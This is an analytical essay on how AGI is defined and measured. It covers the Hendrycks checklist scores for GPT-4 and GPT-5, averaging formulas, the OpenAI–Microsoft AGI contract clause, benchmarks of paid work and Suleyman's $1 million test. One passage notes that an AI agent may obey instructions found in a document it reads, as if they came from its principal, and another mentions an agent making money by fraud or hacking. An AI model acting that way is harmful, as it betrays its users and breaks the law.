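In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published a checklist that produces a score. They took its structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of research on mental tests.

The theory is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people a variety of tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but are no better than others at comparing musical notes, the two repetition tests probably depend on the same ability. The result is a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones such as working memory above them, and the g factor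 at the top.

Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed this scheme since around 2000. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop its current version, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scheme the best-supported model of human cognition, though they point readers to critics who dispute parts of it.

### Ten abilities and their scores

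By their standard, an AGI has to match a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The table lists their ten abilities, with a typical task for each and the scores out of ten that they gave two models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe what Iran's Guardian Council does | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
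| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra and geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the missing figure in a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick first read two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
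| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close a row of browser tabs with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks have pass marks. For full points in arithmetic, a model needs more than 95% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. For science, it needs the top grade in two different Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. Hendrycks and colleagues accept such results only after checking that the model hasn't memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions.

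The pass marks are set at different levels of human ability. On the speed tasks, a model has to match the average well-educated adult. The top Advanced Placement grade corresponds to roughly the best fifth of the pupils who take the exam. Full points on the pattern puzzles require a score at the 90th percentile, which only about one person in ten reaches. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree.

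"A Definition of AGI" gives no score for a person who took the whole battery. This is a serious omission, because without one nobody can say how far below 100% a typical graduate would score, or how far GPT-5's 57% is below the graduate's score. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework would avoid the problem by giving people the same tasks as the machines.

The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 partly reflects the addition of image and sound processing. The version of GPT-4 that was tested could process neither, so it got no points for sight or hearing. About 12 of the 30 points came from tasks that depend on those senses, and most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning and writing.

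GPT-5's profile is jagged in a way no ordinary person's is. It earned full marks for geometry and calculus but none for visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes mentally and reading clock faces. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd similarly considers the models of early 2026 superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. Some people were already calling GPT-5.3 AGI at the time.

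### Memory and its substitutes

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. To test this ability, an examiner presents some material in one session and asks about it in a new one, after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience. The material might be a face with a name, the plot of a short story, or an instruction to sign formal emails in a certain way. The examiner must turn off internet search and other external tools.

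Language models fail to retain what they work out from one session to the next because developers normally fix a model's internal parameters at the end of training. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. A new session begins with an empty window, so the model loses whatever it worked out in the last one.

Engineers have found workarounds that make this less noticeable to users. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for an unrelated weakness. The main example is the very large context window. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase, and the model appears to know the project. But the model has to process all that material again each time, which takes a lot of computation and can overload its attention, and the method fails on work that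 needs weeks of accumulated context.

Internet search is the other example. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, on a test that includes questions such as what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never happened. A model that looks things up makes fewer of these mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two separate problems: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update.

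The difference between remembering information and looking it up matters, even if it may seem harsh to deny a machine the notebooks and search engines that people use. A new employee who had to reread every past email each morning would not keep the job for long, however fast they read.

It is less clear what counts as a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. Some assistants instead save notes about a user and reread them later, which could be enough to pass the task about signing emails. The ban on external tools seems to exclude such notes, but internet search is the only tool named in the rules, and even that is allowed for questions about current affairs. ARC Prize's testers faced the same difficulty in deciding whether memory kept by a harness belongs to the system.

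### Scores for newer models

No score for a 2026 model seems to have been published. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When they published the definition, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people who grade a model by hand to reach different totals, but results from other tests give some idea of what a grader would find. GPT-5 lost three points for on-the-spot reasoning, two on the pattern puzzles and one on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate these tasks to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, on which models have since improved greatly. GPT-6 Astra would probably recover some or all of those points, which would raise the total from 57% to at most 60%. Long-term memory is worth more than three times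 as many points, and Astra's lower score on the harness that discarded its reasoning suggests that it still depends on software to store information for it.

The definition has played little part in the arguments of 2026. Forrester points out that Gary Marcus, one of its co-authors, responded to the claim that Astra was AGI by citing the tasks in his bet with Brundage. The phrase "well-educated adult" is more widely used than the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform such an adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim fails under the psychological definition but holds under a looser one that counts only task performance.

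### Averages and weak points

A system that scores 90% on nine of the abilities and zero on the tenth has an average score of 81%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together) is zero. With an average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, it can't make up for a score of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the average score but warn against relying on it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and say that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still be severely limited. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

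Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single number that reflects weak points. The proposal uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For very large negative values of p, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for all values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

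| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58% comes from an earlier set of scores. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is more surprising, because one of its scores is zero and the mean should therefore be zero too. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of the full mark, to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends heavily on that number, and nothing about the model's abilities favours one choice over another. With GPT-5's current scores, a millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, a billionth gives 8%, and one hundredth gives 39%.

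The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, but a single zero still lowers it sharply. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38%, the same as a system that scored 38% on all ten. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storing memories. Based on the current scores, this change would add three points to the ordinary average and raise the combined measure from about 24% to about 54%.

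Such a large jump might be right if memory limits every other ability. But a model can score zero on part of this battery and still have some of the ability being tested. For visual reasoning, for instance, it gets two points if it is proficient at every kind of task on the list, and zero otherwise. A formula this sensitive to zeros needs a finer scale.

Fourati defends the stricter approach by pointing out that extreme imbalances in people's abilities usually accompany impairment. Deaf adults are a counterexample, because their missing points for hearing would pull a geometric mean close to zero. An ordinary average would describe their abilities much more accurately. Losing the ability to form new memories does far more damage than losing hearing, so a sensible formula should treat some abilities as essential and others as replaceable. Neither Hendrycks's average nor Fourati's measure does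 this.

As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's combined measure of 24% is close to the 18% that its best version scored on ARC-AGI-2, while its ordinary average is far from that score. The match was probably a coincidence, because Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on the same puzzles, yet its combined measure can't be much above 38% if it still can't store memories.

### A theory about people, applied to machines

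Factor analysis finds abilities by comparing people, so it can detect only abilities in which people differ. Almost every adult knows the difference between a request from their boss and a sentence in a document they are reading, so no intelligence test measures this. An AI agent may confuse the two and obey the document. A machine could in principle score 100% and still lack an ability so basic that psychologists never had reason to test it.

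Some of the tests also measure something different in a model than in a person. Reaction time in people reflects the nervous system, but a model's reaction time depends partly on the chips that run it and on how many other customers are using them. New hardware could therefore raise its speed score without any change to the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any definition has to start from them. They give on-the-spot reasoning the same ten points as every other ability. It strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, which might justify extra weight, but the correlation may not hold for AI. That uncertainty is a good reason not to treat pattern puzzles as a measure of overall intelligence, though it doesn't answer the worry about abilities missing from the list.

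The 2012 list has separate entries for motivation, emotion and physical action. The newer list omits bodily skills because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's parts. It divides social skills among other abilities, so recognising a facial expression counts as vision and working out what somebody believes counts as reasoning. Its examples are in English, and some of the cultural ones are American.

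### The choice of weights

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the framework divides the abilities. Memory accounts for 30 of the 100 points because it counts as three abilities. GPT-5 would score 27% on those three alone and 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone.

The weights within each ability are no easier to defend. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning is worth one, the same as knowledge of popular culture. Few people would say that transcription is four times as important to general intelligence as planning.

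Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one of many reasonable choices, and say they wanted to reward breadth. Reporting the profile, as they recommend, solves most of the problem for anyone who wants to know what a system can do. It doesn't help someone who needs a yes or no answer unless the system scores 100%, in which case the weights don't matter because it has passed everything.

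### Economic value

The framework also doesn't measure whether a system can do useful work. This may seem the most important omission to the many companies and governments that care about AGI mainly because of its effect on jobs and profits.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, and say their score does not directly predict automation. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

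The argument is sound as a point about definitions, and GPT-5 is a converse example. Businesses found many uses for GPT-5 even though it scored 57% and could remember nothing from one day to the next. An employer deciding whether to automate a job would learn more from testing the model on that job than from its score for rhythm or reaction time.

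## Economic definitions: OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An employer who tries out a model on a job is roughly applying this definition. A system can meet it without being able to mentally rotate shapes or remember a limerick, as long as it does what people are paid to do. Employers already record wages and hours, so an examiner could use labour market data to weight tasks instead of inventing the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues had to. The definition also seemed concrete enough to use in a contract, and for nearly seven years AGI was a condition that could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

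OpenAI has not always used this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives the same mission but defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Paraphrases also change the definition. Fortune (2025) described the public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version excludes bricklaying and most of nursing by adding "cognitive", replaces "outperform" with the easier standard of "as well as", and omits the requirement of autonomy.

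### What an examiner would have to settle

"Most" work could mean most tasks, most working hours, most wages or most jobs, which are bundles of tasks that one person has to coordinate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys of experts in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Those forecasts are too old to be much use as dates, but the gap of nearly 70 years shows how much experts' estimates depend on the wording.

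The charter makes no exception for physical work, so read literally, it requires robots, or at least a system that could control them. It also does not address unpaid work. If wages are the measure of economic value, the same childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does.

Autonomy is a matter of degree. Suppose a report takes an analyst seven hours. A model drafts one in minutes, the analyst spends an hour checking it, and half the drafts are so poor that the analyst has to start again. The average report now takes 1 + 0.5 × 7, or 4.5 hours. The firm saves more than a third of the analyst's time with a system that few people would call highly autonomous.

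How much business an AI system takes from lawyers also depends on its cost. It may take most of their business if it writes slightly worse leases for a hundredth of the fee, or none if it writes better leases but costs more than hiring a lawyer.

### One system, several results

Imagine a small economy with 100 kinds of task and a system that outperforms people at all the routine office tasks and nothing else.

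| Type of work | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | 60 | 400 | $20 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Physical work and care | 20 | 400 | $20 | $8,000 | No |
| Expert and managerial work | 20 | 200 | $60 | $12,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | $28,000 | |

If "most" means more than half, the system passes by number of tasks (60%) but fails by hours (40%) and wages (29%). If an examiner leaves out physical work and care, the same system scores 75% by tasks, 67% by hours and 40% by wages, so it also passes by hours.

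Wages seem closest to what the charter means by "economically valuable", but once a machine can do a kind of work, competition tends to push the price of that work down towards the cost of running the machine. If an hour's worth of office work drops from $20 to $1, the economy spends $400 a week on it instead of $8,000, while the other two types of work still cost $20,000. Office work then makes up 2% of the total, so the system's share of valuable work falls from 29% to 2%, even though it does the same work as before.

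People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which offsets part of the fall in its share of spending. In this example, though, customers would have to buy 20 times as much office work to restore its former share. Something similar happened to farming, which once occupied most people in what are now rich countries and today accounts for a small part of their output.

If work is valued at current prices, the threshold can rise as machines improve, because spending shifts to work that only people can still do. An examiner could prevent this by fixing the list of jobs and their weights at a date such as 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, but the test would then leave out every job invented since.

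### The definition in the contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost exactly the charter's words.

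The charter's definition of AGI was no more measurable once it was copied into a contract, so much depended on who would apply it. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover any such system. This gave OpenAI a powerful bargaining position because Microsoft was building products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes a decision by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030.

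Musk used the same vagueness for a different purpose. Fletcher and Khan report his claim in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. The question mattered legally because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. A judge ruling on it would have had only the charter's one-sentence definition, which doesn't list the work a system must do, how to weight each kind of work, or what score counts as a pass.

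### A threshold of $100 billion

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in terms of profit. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

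OpenAI had capped what early investors could earn, and the $100 billion threshold was the point at which its systems could earn enough to pay them in full. The threshold makes sense as a way of deciding when investors had received what they were promised, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a general system might earn little if competitors sold something just as good.

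The profit threshold is also open to dispute. "Ability to generate" could refer to profits already earned or to a forecast. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would show that an AI had generated the profit, and whether it would have to create new economic value itself. If ordinary product accounting is the answer, they suggest, the threshold amounts to a period, perhaps ten years, during which Microsoft benefits from the technology.

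The definition mainly benefited Microsoft, since OpenAI's board could hardly declare AGI the following spring if the contract required systems capable of earning $100 billion. The sums behind the clause came out at the trial. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote had the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. If the contractual definition tracked investors' entitlements, the threshold for AGI would have risen with them, regardless of any change in the technology.

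The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the problem with catastrophe bonds, in which investors accept the risk of a hurricane or pandemic in exchange for payments. Early bonds had vague terms, and one reinsurer spent five years in a legal fight with bondholders over what was covered after a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place. A profit threshold, like wind speed, is easier to observe than the event it stands for, but a company's profits are much more loosely connected to the generality of its software than wind speed is to storm damage.

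### The expert panel

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI.

OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

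Microsoft gained protection from a premature declaration by OpenAI, which it had reportedly worried about. OpenAI could still start the process, since the panel would verify declarations and had no announced power to make them. OpenAI also had a financial reason to start early, because a favourable verdict would stop its payments. Fletcher and Khan think that such a threshold can also reward delay and vagueness about what systems can do, and either incentive is bad for a definition.

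The agreement made it clearer who would decide, but OpenAI's announcement didn't give the panel's standard, members or voting rules. The restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which had been the original basis for the $100 billion figure. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition in that passage.

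### The end of the clause

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new contract terms that no longer depended on the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their agreement.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
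|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | OpenAI winds it down, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
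| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of revenue from selling OpenAI's models | None |
| Other cloud companies | Could not offer OpenAI's models through its programming interface until AGI | Can offer all OpenAI products, which normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reports that the companies scrapped the clause. The expert verification that Fletcher and Khan describe was therefore part of the earlier arrangement. Under the announced terms, the payments would not change if OpenAI's president said that AGI is here.

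Both companies gained. OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google, and its payments to Microsoft have a cap, which GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion. Microsoft no longer has to wonder whether somebody will trigger the clause. A person familiar with its position told The Irish Times that it gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

These terms still appeared to be in force in late October 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, almost 11% of its revenue. Microsoft did not separate revenue share from payments for cloud services. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate exactly what a verdict of AGI would have cost it under the old terms, but the sum would clearly have been large enough to make any expert's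 definition worth disputing.

The clause's history suggests that the charter's definition of AGI was hard to use as a contractual test. OpenAI and Microsoft had the legal resources and the incentive to write a workable one. They began with the charter's definition, reportedly replaced it with a profit figure, then left the decision to experts, and finally chose fixed dates and a sum of money, which are easy to enforce because they don't depend on what AGI means. Outside the contract, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less weight on a future AGI than the charter had and more on present concerns.

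### Measuring paid work

A contract may not need a test of economic ability, but employers still need to know what AI systems can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats economic definitions as indeterminate without evidence that AI is replacing labour. Researchers have come closest to providing that evidence by testing models on samples of paid work.

OpenAI released one such benchmark, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet, and the model receives the instructions and reference files at the start. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch the best model,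 Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index gave a very different impression. The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published it in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

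APEX-Agents, a benchmark that the hiring and data company Mercor released in January 2026, falls between the two. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An agent has to find what it needs among the files and applications of a simulated office, and graders check the result against a list of criteria. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt.

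Developers have released much stronger models since these results, so the scores are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging the systems of October 2026. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produced very different scores in late 2025, even though the models were of similar strength.

Task length explains only part of the gap. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the median freelance project took 11.5 hours. The tasks differ more in the kind of work they involve. Much of GDPval consists of documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle best, while many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional designs. An agent also has to check such work by looking at it or listening to it, and the models of 2025 were bad at that.

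The scoring rules widen the gap. On GDPval, a model can win with a flawed report if the expert's report is worse, and the figures above count ties in its favour. A freelance project usually has to work as a whole. Agents failed by delivering corrupt files, leaving parts unfinished, or drawing a house inconsistently across a set of drawings, which a client would reject even if each drawing looked good by itself.

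Small failure rates compound in work of this kind. If an agent gets each part of a project right 80% of the time, and the parts are independent, it completes a ten-part project only about 11% of the time. The agent would score 80% on a test that graded the parts separately, but a client who wanted a finished project would care about the 11%.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Somebody has already decided what the task is, gathered the files and written clear instructions. The model doesn't have to question a confused client or revise its work after criticism. A high score is good evidence that a professional could delegate such tasks to the model and check the results, but it isn't evidence that the model could do the professional's job.

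None of the three benchmarks measures "most economically valuable work". They leave out physical labour, and their main scores give each task or project equal weight. GDPval, for example, has about 30 tasks for each occupation, although some occupations pay far more in total wages than others. A GDPval score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of the paid work in its 44 occupations, let alone in the whole economy.

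Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test" that comes closer to employment. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. His version specifies the weights and the pass mark, and its judge is an employer with money at stake. The weights would still need to be fixed at a particular date, since the wages of automated jobs would fall, and the trial would need to last long enough to expose mistakes that employers discover only after several months.

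## Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence

Mustafa Suleyman proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI) in *The Coming Wave*, which he published with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. The book also proposes a "modern Turing test" for ACI, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The result depends on whether customers buy what the system sells, whereas Mann's test depends on whether an employer hires the agent.

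### A middle layer

In their summary of *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman complain that the 2023 debate had split between two subjects: the AI already in people's phones and cars, and AGI or superintelligence, which might threaten humanity at some unknown date. They expected something with enormous practical effects to arrive between the two, and thought people were neglecting it.

Suleyman objected to arguing about intelligence at all. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he called intelligence a "pretty unclear, hazy concept" and a "distraction", according to a Business Insider report that Loosley (2024) reposted as *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. He wanted researchers to look instead at whether an agent could talk to people, plan, schedule and organise. He did not claim that AGI was impossible. Campanella (2024), reviewing the book, notes only that Suleyman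 warns against setting a timeline for it.

He had the same complaint about the Turing test. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* quotes him as saying that passing it reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan ahead.

P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* quotes the book's definition of ACI as "the point at which AI can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". The book calls this a "middle layer" that begins when a system passes the modern Turing test and ends before "runaway 'superintelligence'".

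"Complex" and "minimal" are as open to interpretation as "most" is in other definitions. Early accounts also differ about who chooses the goals. Bhaskar and Suleyman write of "predetermined goals", but according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), ACI programs set goals themselves. The test combines the two, since a person tells the agent to make money and the agent decides what to sell.

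### From idea to sale

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, gives the fullest version of the rules. The agent has to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months". In a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative* (2023), he describes how an agent could do this. It would research online what people like, invent a product, and contact a manufacturer, perhaps in China, to negotiate the design and price. It would then arrange for the supplier to ship directly to buyers, list the product on Amazon or a similar site, and create the marketing.

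Suleyman told Marketplace that making money was not necessarily the goal and that the dollar was just a convenient unit for measuring progress. The dollar is a more definite unit than those in most proposals. The test also has a clear threshold of $1 million, and it doesn't require choosing a group of people for comparison because the agent is measured against that threshold.

In 2023 Suleyman thought language models could already outline a business strategy and draft some of the copy. They still lacked what developers call hierarchical planning, the ability to connect many goals and subgoals into one process. They also needed a reliable memory and up-to-date information about things such as components and shipping.

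He expected a pass to be "a seismic moment for the world economy", because people do so much business through screens that an AI could use too. A company might then need only a small team of managers to check the work of its AI. But the test requires an agent to act in the real world, which worried him enough to recommend a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone put such a system into use.

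### The wording of January 2026

By January 2026 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and had shortened the test to whether an agent can "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million" (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). This version no longer mentions a retail website or a time limit, and it adds the word "legally".

The new word rules out fraud, theft and hacking, which might otherwise be the quickest ways to pass. Suleyman had warned in his 2023 essay that capable systems would be able to hack their owners' rivals. But legality is harder to check than a bank balance. An examiner would have to decide which country's law applies and how long to wait, since a regulator may not notice an unsafe product or a misleading advertisement for years. Staying within the law also requires some human help, because his rules have a person open the bank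 account and sign the contracts.

Dropping the retail website could change the test more, because a program that only traded shares or cryptocurrency might now qualify. In 2023, Verdict had already described the test as growing the money "through a series of investments", which the essay's wording does not allow. In a late 2025 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Suleyman himself asked for "a 10X return on investment". Diamandis quotes him in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*.

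He probably still has a retail business in mind, though. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) summarises an interview he gave the Financial Times in February 2026. In that summary, the agent again has to invent a product, build a business and market it.

Suleyman has also changed how he relates ACI to AGI, and the gap he expects between them has shrunk. In 2023 he suggested watching for ACI instead of AGI, and expected it "long before we get to an AGI". In January 2026 he called it the next big milestone on the way to AGI. According to the Stellar Moments summary, he expected an AI to pass his test during 2026, and a "professional-grade AGI", able to do most of a regular professional's daily tasks, 12 to 18 months after the interview. UTS (2026), a sceptical article, describes the forecast of professional-grade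 AGI as a death knell for white-collar workers and calls the renewed coverage of it "slop".

### Forecasts and their due dates

| When he made it | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | An AI system will pass the test within two years | June 2025 |
| July 2023 | A pass "could be as little as two years away" | July 2025 at the earliest |
| September 2023, with Bhaskar | ACI will arrive in two to five years | September 2025 to September 2028 |
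| January 2024 | AI will be able to create and run a business within five years, and certainly before the end of the decade | January 2029, or the end of 2029 at the latest |
| December 2025 | Agents will pass within about two years | Around the end of 2027 |
| February 2026 | Models will pass this year | End of 2026 |

By Suleyman's own account, the first forecast failed, since he was still waiting for a pass six months after it came due. The source for his December 2025 forecast is the notes in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). The July 2023 version can't fail in the same way, because he stated only what could happen.

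The January 2024 forecast, which Business Insider reported from Davos, has the latest deadline but the strictest conditions. Suleyman expected the necessary abilities to be cheap and widely available by then, and perhaps open source, so one successful agent in a company's laboratory would not fulfill the forecast.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI actions*, Suleyman, after joining Microsoft, expected models to act mostly on their own within two years, but thought that consistent performance would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times as much computing power. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but developers choose their own version numbers, so the name is weak evidence of reliability.

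### What the rules leave open

Anyone running the test would first have to settle several rules besides the million-dollar threshold, each of which can be read strictly or leniently.

| Rule | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as $1 million | Cash left after all costs | Total sales |
| Human help | Only what the law requires | A person approves products, prices and advertisements |
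| Time limit | Three months | None |
| Attempts | One, announced in advance | Any number, with only the successes made public |
| Accounts and reputation | A new seller whom nobody knows to be an AI | An old account with good reviews, or a famous owner |
| Running costs | The agent pays for its computing from the $100,000 | The developer pays |

The target is much harder to reach if it means $1 million in cash rather than in total sales. Suppose an agent starts with $100,000, sells a lamp for $40 that costs $34 to make, ship and advertise, and puts all its money into each new batch. Its total sales pass $1 million with the sixth batch, when it has about $265,000 in the bank, but it needs 15 batches to have $1 million in cash. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the target as a $1 million profit, which is stricter still because the agent would have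 to finish with $1.1 million.

The time limit matters even more. Hackaday joked that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could pass the test given enough time. At 7% a year, an investment takes about 34 years to grow tenfold. To do that in six months, an agent has to increase its money by 47% every month.

Suleyman's rules on human help also vary. In the 2023 essay, a person can "approve various points", but in the Marketplace interview he mentions only a little intervention for legal reasons, and in the summary with Bhaskar the agent makes its million "on its own". Approval can be much more help than it seems. If the agent suggests ten products and an experienced retailer rejects the nine that wouldn't sell, the retailer has supplied the judgment the test is supposed to measure.

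An established reputation could help as much as a good adviser. Shoppers are more likely to trust a seller with thousands of good reviews, and a well-known AI company could attract customers just by announcing that its agent had opened a shop, though they would then be buying because of the novelty.

Metatrends claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has already passed the test. The researcher Andy Ayrey released it on the social network X in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen liked its posts enough to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and the value of its digital wallet rose above $1 million.

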